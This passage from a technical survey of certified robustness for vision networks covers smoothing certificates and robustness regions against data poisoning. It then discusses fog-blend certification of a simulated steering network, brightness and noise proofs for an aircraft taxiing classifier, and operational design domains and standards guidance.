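| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none reported | |

Smoothing takes 2,000 runs of the model per picture in this test, while the proxy takes 50 to choose the label and one to approve it. A system can also use the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. It then approves about as many inputs as smoothing does, but still takes 829 runs on average at radius 0.14. For comparison, the largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius, with a guarantee for each input.

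The proxy now guarantees that, averaged over future inputs and possible calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs are approved even though an attack has changed the answer. The rate of such errors can be higher for a rare class, for an unlucky calibration set, or if the type of input changes. The proxy no longer guarantees that an approved answer is stable for any particular input. The 5% guarantee also holds only if the attacker does not know the random noise in advance and does not choose which original inputs the system receives.

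The 5% is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approves only 29% of the pictures, so the guarantee alone allows about one in six approvals to be false, although the measured rate was far lower.

Errors can also add up over a union of families. If a system used five proxies for five families, each with a 5% limit on false approvals, an attacker who chose the weakest family for each input could cause false approvals on up to 25% of inputs. To keep the total at 5%, each proxy would need a 1% limit, which would make it approve fewer inputs. Worst-case certificates for the same model have no error allowance to divide among families.

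### A region instead of a radius

When a family has several parameters, a single radius doesn't show how they affect each other. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, propose reporting a robustness region instead. They study poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data, and backdoors, in which the attacker also adds a trigger to the input at test time. Their threat model has four limits: the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The robustness region contains every combination of limits under which the model's answer stays the same.

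Their defense trains many models on small random samples of the training data, adds noise to the examples and the test input, and takes a vote. Suppose each sample contains 100 examples and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5. The table uses a simple bound from their framework to give the share of a two-class vote that the winner needs.

| Altered training examples | Each changed by up to 0.5 | Each changed without limit | Each changed by up to 0.5, trigger up to 0.25 |
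|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 66.5% | over 89.4% | over 79.9% |
| 1% | over 78.8% | impossible | over 88.2% |

With 80% of the vote, the answer is safe if the attacker slightly alters 1% of the examples, or slightly alters 0.5% and adds the trigger, but not if the attacker slightly alters 1% and adds the trigger. The amount of poisoning the answer can withstand therefore can't be given as a single number.

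In tests on telling ones from sevens in MNIST, Rose and Oprea's method kept a certified accuracy above 45% against backdoor attacks that altered 2% of the examples, while an earlier method's had dropped to zero. The limit on each change stops helping once it is large, and on MNIST a limit of 2 gave nearly the same certificates as no limit. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

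The same kind of report would suit rotation and brightness. In the example at the start of this section, the region contains every combination of rotation and dimming for which 0.015 times the angle plus 1.5 times the dimming is below 0.25. Regions are harder to rank than radii, because one model may tolerate more rotation and another more dimming.

### The costs of staying narrow

Keeping each family separate avoids most of these drawbacks, but the number of proofs grows. Ten families need ten certificates for their union. They also form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, without counting different orders. If each smoothing certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, the confidence that all ten hold can fall as low as 99%.

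Separate smoothing certificates may apply to different models. A blur certificate applies to a classifier that votes over blurred copies of the input, while a rotation certificate applies to one that votes over copies with pixel noise. The rotation certificate therefore doesn't cover a system that uses the blur classifier. Bound propagation avoids this problem because it can certify one network for several perturbation families in turn.

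Larger separate certificates do not cover combinations of perturbations either. In the example with a margin of 0.25, the network could have certificates for rotations up to 16 degrees and for dimming up to 0.16. It would still change its answer if the image were both rotated by nine degrees and dimmed by 0.09, as might happen when a camera tilts at dusk.

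## How a choice of family can be justified and checked

Certifying a model against more perturbations lowers its accuracy and takes more computation, so engineers have to leave some perturbations out and need a reason for the ones they include. Researchers offer five kinds of reason. All but the last depend on a claim about the world that evidence could contradict.

| Ground | What it claims | What would count against it |
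|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The right answer stays the same throughout the set | People give some of the changed inputs a different label |
| Physical model | The formula produces what a sensor would record | Real recordings differ, or the network reacts to them differently |
| Attacker's cost | Changes outside the set cost too much or attract attention | Attackers use cheap changes outside the set |
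| Operating conditions | The system will meet these conditions and no others | Records from use contain other conditions |
| Convenience | The set allows fast proofs or comparison with earlier papers | No fact about real inputs |

Tests with people can refute the first ground but not prove it, because people can look at only a few members of the set. The MNIST study refuted it for large ℓ∞ balls.

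Records of real attacks can test claims about how much effort an attack takes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing small pixel changes. Between July and December 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including with masks, deepfakes and videos of other people. A small norm ball covers almost none of these attacks. However, the phishing sample would miss any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, because only uncertain cases reached the analysts.

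Choosing a family of perturbations for convenience is justified when comparing training methods, but it gives no reason to think the certificate covers what a deployed system will encounter.

### A steering network in simulated fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tested a physical justification for a family of perturbations by checking how a network reacts to them. They trained four small networks to steer a car at a constant 20 miles per hour in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun.

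They rejected norm balls because a ball large enough to contain a night picture also contains pictures that no camera could take. Researchers who certify rotations rejected them for much the same reason.

Their first replacement was a standard formula for fog, due to Koschmieder. For a point at distance d, it gives the pixel value

clear value × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd)),

where β is the density of the fog and A is its brightness. The formula matched the road area of the simulator's fog pictures fairly well, with an R² of 0.848, which means that it accounted for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so Ghalan and colleagues abandoned it. One likely reason is that R² gives every pixel in the area the same importance, whereas steering may depend on a few pixels at the lane markings. Formulas for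 night failed in the same way.

Photographs of real roads were unsuitable too. One dataset pairs pictures taken in bad and clear conditions, but the two come from separate drives, so the camera position and the scene also differ. The simulator can render both pictures from exactly the same position. Ghalan and colleagues therefore used the straight line between them:

x(s) = clear + s × (condition − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

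If a pixel is 0.6 in the clear picture and 0.8 in fog, it is 0.7 at s = 0.5. A single number, s, controls all the pixels, which keeps the bounds tight. The construction also provides evidence about the correct steering, which is the same in both pictures because the car is at the same place on the same road.

### Where the steering tolerance comes from

A steering network outputs a number, so the certificate has to limit how far that number moves. Ghalan and colleagues derived the limit from the width of the lane:

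1. **Room.** The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so the car can move (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to either side of the centre.
2. **Heading.** At speed v, with a distance L between the axles, a constant steering error Δδ turns the car off course by (v/L) × Δδ × t after t seconds.
3. **Drift.** The sideways speed is v times that angle. Adding it up over T seconds gives a drift of v²T²Δδ/(2L).
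4. **Limit.** With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, the drift reaches 0.668 m when the steering error is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

The least certain number is T, the time a steering error lasts before the car corrects it. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway. This partly guarantees that the certificates agree with driving there, although the highway verdicts stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of T. The arterial is a more independent test because they reused the highway value of 1.85 seconds.

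To certify a network, they took camera positions along the whole route, 133 of them on the arterial. At each position they divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used bound propagation to bound how far the steering could move from its value in the clear picture. They averaged these deviations over the route. The network passes if no choice of strengths, even with a different s at each position, takes the average beyond 0.0120. The certificate takes a few minutes to compute, whereas testing every combination of ten strengths per position would take 10¹³³ drives.

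### What the certificates found

The table compares the certificates with drives at full strength (s = 1). It leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all four conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
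| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all four conditions | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

The two methods agree in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, no single strength took the average past the limit, but a pattern of strengths that varied along the road took it to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The camera positions are about 14 metres apart, and the set allows any change of strength between neighbours. Fog can lie in patches, but a road does not alternate between day and night every 14 metres. The refusal for night may therefore be due to too broad a set, which could be tested by limiting how quickly the strength s can change along the road.

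Ghalan and colleagues give more weight to the results for the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. In fog, its average deviation was 0.69 of the limit at full strength but 1.01 at s = 0.41. Under low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at s = 0.60. In both cases, the network would have received a certificate that covered only the full-strength pictures. Since the car left the lane on every lap, they conclude that the network failed in conditions between those tested.

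The driving results don't support that explanation. The car failed at full strength, where its average deviation was within the limit, and a worse value at s = 0.41 cannot explain a failure at s = 1. More likely, the errors that took the car out of its lane barely affected the average. Deviations to the left and right cancel out over a route, and brief ones change the average very little. A deviation of five times the limit at two neighbouring positions could last about three seconds, long enough for the car to leave the lane, but would add only 0.075 of the limit to the average over 133 positions. The clear-trained highway network also left its lane under low sun, although its average stayed within the limit at every strength. Ghalan and colleagues had first tested the single worst picture instead of the average, but that test rejected networks that drove well.

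The fog result is also fragile, since lowering T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the 1.01 just inside the limit. The low-sun result is sturdier and would still be 1.23 times the limit at T = 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for surprised drivers.

A certificate did not mean better driving either. On the arterial, the network trained in all four conditions was certified under low sun, even though it drifted up to 2.19 feet, all the room available. It was not certified at night, when it drifted only 1.00 foot. The certificate measures how much a condition changes the steering, so it does not count errors that the network already makes in clear conditions.

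The study shows that bound propagation can search a family of conditions at strengths the driving tests did not cover, and that some of the largest deviations occur at those strengths. Finding out whether the car would fail there requires driving tests at intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave for later work.

### Whether a blend is a real fog level

A blend at s = 0.5 is halfway between two pictures, but it may not look like half as much fog. Koschmieder's formula shows why. The table gives the share of each pixel's value that comes from the fog, assuming the full fog has a density β of 0.05 per metre. The last row is a thinner fog, with β = 0.022, chosen to match the blend at 10 metres.

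| Picture | 10 m away | 20 m away | 50 m away | 200 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fog | 39% | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| Blend at s = 0.5 | 20% | 32% | 46% | 50% |
| Thinner fog | 20% | 36% | 67% | 99% |

The thinner fog hides almost everything at 200 metres, whereas the blend still shows half of the clear view. No fog density matches the blend at every distance. The mismatch is small up to 20 metres, so it may not matter much for a network that follows nearby lane markings. The formula is only a rough guide, since the network's output differed so much between it and the simulator's fog.

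Users can set the density of the simulator's fog, so the blends can be checked directly. One could render fog at several densities from the same positions, find the closest blend for each picture, and compare the network's steering on the picture and the blend. Ghalan and colleagues report no such comparison, although they rejected the fog formula because the network reacted to it differently. Their blends are known to pass the same test only at the two ends, where they are exact by construction.

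Blends are probably less realistic for low sun. In the simulator's low-sun pictures of the arterial, the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow. As the sun sinks, the edge of a shadow moves across the road, so some parts are dark while others are still bright, but a blend darkens the whole road gradually. The worst blend under low sun, at s = 0.60, may therefore show lighting that never occurs on a real evening. At night the simulated car switches on its headlights, so a blend of day and night shows faint headlights in weak daylight.

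Even the endpoint images come from a simulator, so a certificate for a real car would need evidence that the network responds to real fog as it does to simulated fog.

### Noise, brightness and contrast on the runway

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, certified a prototype that Airbus was developing to help pilots identify objects while taxiing. The network reads grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and chooses between aircraft, vehicle, person and no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly. The study covers three families:

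- **Noise** changes each pixel independently by up to ε, which gives an ℓ∞ ball.
- **Brightness** adds the same number, between −β and β, to every pixel.
- **Contrast** multiplies each pixel's difference from a mean value of 0.2585 by a number between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

The brightness proof adds one input to the network, connected to every pixel with weight 1. Limiting this input to the range from −β to β lets an ordinary verifier solve the problem. If each pixel can also vary within a small range, the proof covers noise and brightness together.

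Elboher and colleagues also saved time by using the fact that each set of changes contains all the smaller ones. A proof for one set therefore covers every smaller set, and a counterexample in one set also lies in every larger set. This let them settle about 60% of the questions without running the verifier. The table covers the 1,145 pictures that the network classified correctly, except that the brightness and noise rows leave out 48 whose analysis ran out of time.

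| Change | Limit | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness | ±0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | ±50% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | ±90% | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Noise | ±0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise | ±0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |
| Noise and brightness | ±0.05 and ±0.4 | 6.3% | 48.6% | 45.1% |

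Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some camera noise, while outdoor lighting is hard to predict.

The comparison is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. A brightness change has one parameter, but the noise set lets all 1,024 pixels change separately, so it includes patterns designed to fool the network. Random camera noise would rarely form such a pattern. A bound on the probability of failure under random noise would suit the camera better than a worst-case proof.

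The study gives no reason for its limits, and the largest brightness limit is hard to justify. If a typical pixel is about 0.26, lowering it by 0.5 gives −0.24. A camera would record that pixel as black, and the object would largely disappear. The formula as written keeps the negative value, as TSS does, so some certificates at ±0.5 cover pictures that no camera produces and don't show that the network works on a nearly black picture. Airbus had video from 400 flights over two years, which could have shown how much brightness and contrast vary in practice.

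### From operating conditions to a perturbation set

Aviation and car engineers already document the conditions under which a system must work, which they call its operational design domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes this domain as a list of parameters with their permitted ranges and, where relevant, how often different values occur. The parameters fall into three groups: the environment (such as rain, brightness and blur), the aircraft's operation (such as altitude and roll angle), and the health of the system (such as a failed sensor).

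An operational design domain can justify a perturbation set in a way that others can check. But the domain states absolute conditions and S(x) contains changes from a particular input, so the conditions have to be converted for each input. Suppose the average brightness of pictures in service ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. A picture with an average of 0.3 needs a certificate for changes from −0.1 to +0.5, and one with an average of 0.7 needs −0.5 to +0.1. Using ±0.5 for both covers these changes but adds conditions outside the domain, and using ±0.1 leaves most of the domain uncovered. The limits should therefore differ from picture to picture, but the runway study used the same limits throughout.

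Kaakai and colleagues also show how a documented domain can be wrong. In their example, engineers design a system for take-offs at up to 0.4 times the speed of sound, but heavy cargo aircraft often go faster. Either the system must exclude cargo aircraft, or the engineers missed a requirement. A subtler error occurs when every listed parameter is within range but an unlisted one makes the input unsuitable. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data. For a runway camera, a clean lens might be an unstated condition, and a dirty one could cause errors at permitted levels of brightness and contrast that a certificate for the listed parameters would not reveal.

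Experts also struggle to describe how conditions depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the domain from recorded conditions instead:

1. **Bumps.** Place a bell-shaped bump over each recorded condition xᵢ. Its height αᵢ(x) is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away.
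2. **Combination.** Compute the affinity α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …, which is high near one or more recorded conditions.
3. **Threshold.** Count x as inside the domain if α(x) is at least ζ. Choose ζ using recorded conditions held back from the first step, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a stated share of them.
4. **Correction.** If the domain comes too close to a condition known to be unsuitable, shrink the bump that contributes most there, and repeat as necessary.

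Suppose the records contain wind speeds of 4 and 8 knots, and each bump has a width of 2 knots. At 6 knots both bumps have a height of 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85. At 12 knots the affinity is about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the domain includes 6 knots and excludes 12.

With several parameters, the method can leave gaps that a simpler boundary would fill. If the records contain dense fog with no wind and strong wind with no fog, the smallest convex shape around them also contains moderate fog with moderate wind. The bumps leave that region out unless the data include nearby points. This makes certification easier, because the certificate doesn't have to cover combinations that never occur together.

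The threshold controls how often the domain excludes real conditions, but only if future conditions resemble the recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues' method also cannot add a parameter that nobody recorded, so it reduces the dependence on experts without removing it. It outputs a set of weather or flight conditions, so a certificate for a camera network still needs a way to turn those conditions into images.

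### What official documents ask for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on formal methods for neural networks, comes closest to giving a rule for stating the set. It requires that clearly defined attributes determine the domain, and recommends that the robustness specification limit those attributes. It also requires a criterion for stability, meaning an output that stays the same, to state at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property.

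These clauses require engineers to state the domain but not to justify each limit. An engineer could meet them with brightness changes of ±0.5 and no explanation. The standard does link the set of perturbations to the correct output, because it describes a stability criterion as relying on existing knowledge of the expected output and as suited to domains where that output is known to be similar. It also allows accurate comparisons between networks only for the same task, domain and objective, which rules out ranking an ℓ2 certificate against one for rotation.

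A draft third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of inputs than formal proofs. Testers could use them to look for failures outside the certified set.

The NIST guide is voluntary, and it makes no recommendation about how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Its most useful point for choosing a set, which Gilmer and colleagues also made, is that realistic attacks must satisfy constraints that differ by field. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs when applied to network traffic or other security data.

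According to Elboher and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sees formal verification as a likely way to meet its requirements, but considers current methods limited in scale and in the properties they can express. In its roadmap, EASA also calls for stability guarantees that are more general than those around individual inputs. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA applies the idea of an operational design domain to any AI-based system, not just to vehicles.

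Industry guidance may become more specific. The approach by Kaakai and colleagues contributes to a joint document by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. It would require a learned model to behave correctly at the limits of its domain, including permitted combinations of extreme values. Separate certificates for brightness and blur would not be enough to show this.

### What to report with a certificate

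Along with a certificate, a reader needs the family of perturbations, its size, the reason for choosing it, the changes it is known to leave out, and evidence that the same answer is correct for every input in the set. The table gives these for the steering and runway studies.

| Item | Steering study | Runway study |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Blends of clear and degraded pictures from the same position | Noise, brightness, contrast, and noise with brightness |
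| Size | s from 0 to 1, chosen separately at each position | Noise up to 0.2, brightness up to 0.5, contrast up to 90% |
| Reason | Cars meet fog, night and low sun, and the simulator renders the end pictures | Cameras and outdoor conditions cause such changes, but no reason for the limits |
| Known exclusions | Rain, snow, glare, dust, and combinations of conditions | Contrast combined with noise or brightness, and other changes such as blur |
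| Evidence that the right answer holds | Same road and position, but no check that the blends are realistic | Example pictures, but no labelling test |

Whoever specifies the family should give a unit for its size and say whether changes can occur together. The list of exclusions will need updating, because people discover missing conditions when a system is in use. Evidence about labels matters most at the edge of the set, where the changes are largest, so people should look there first.

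Certificates chosen for convenience can use the same form. For an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the reason would be that it allows comparison with earlier papers. The exclusions would include rotations, shifts and most changes in lighting. The evidence about labels would include the finding that roughly 3% of test pictures appeared to change class within that radius.
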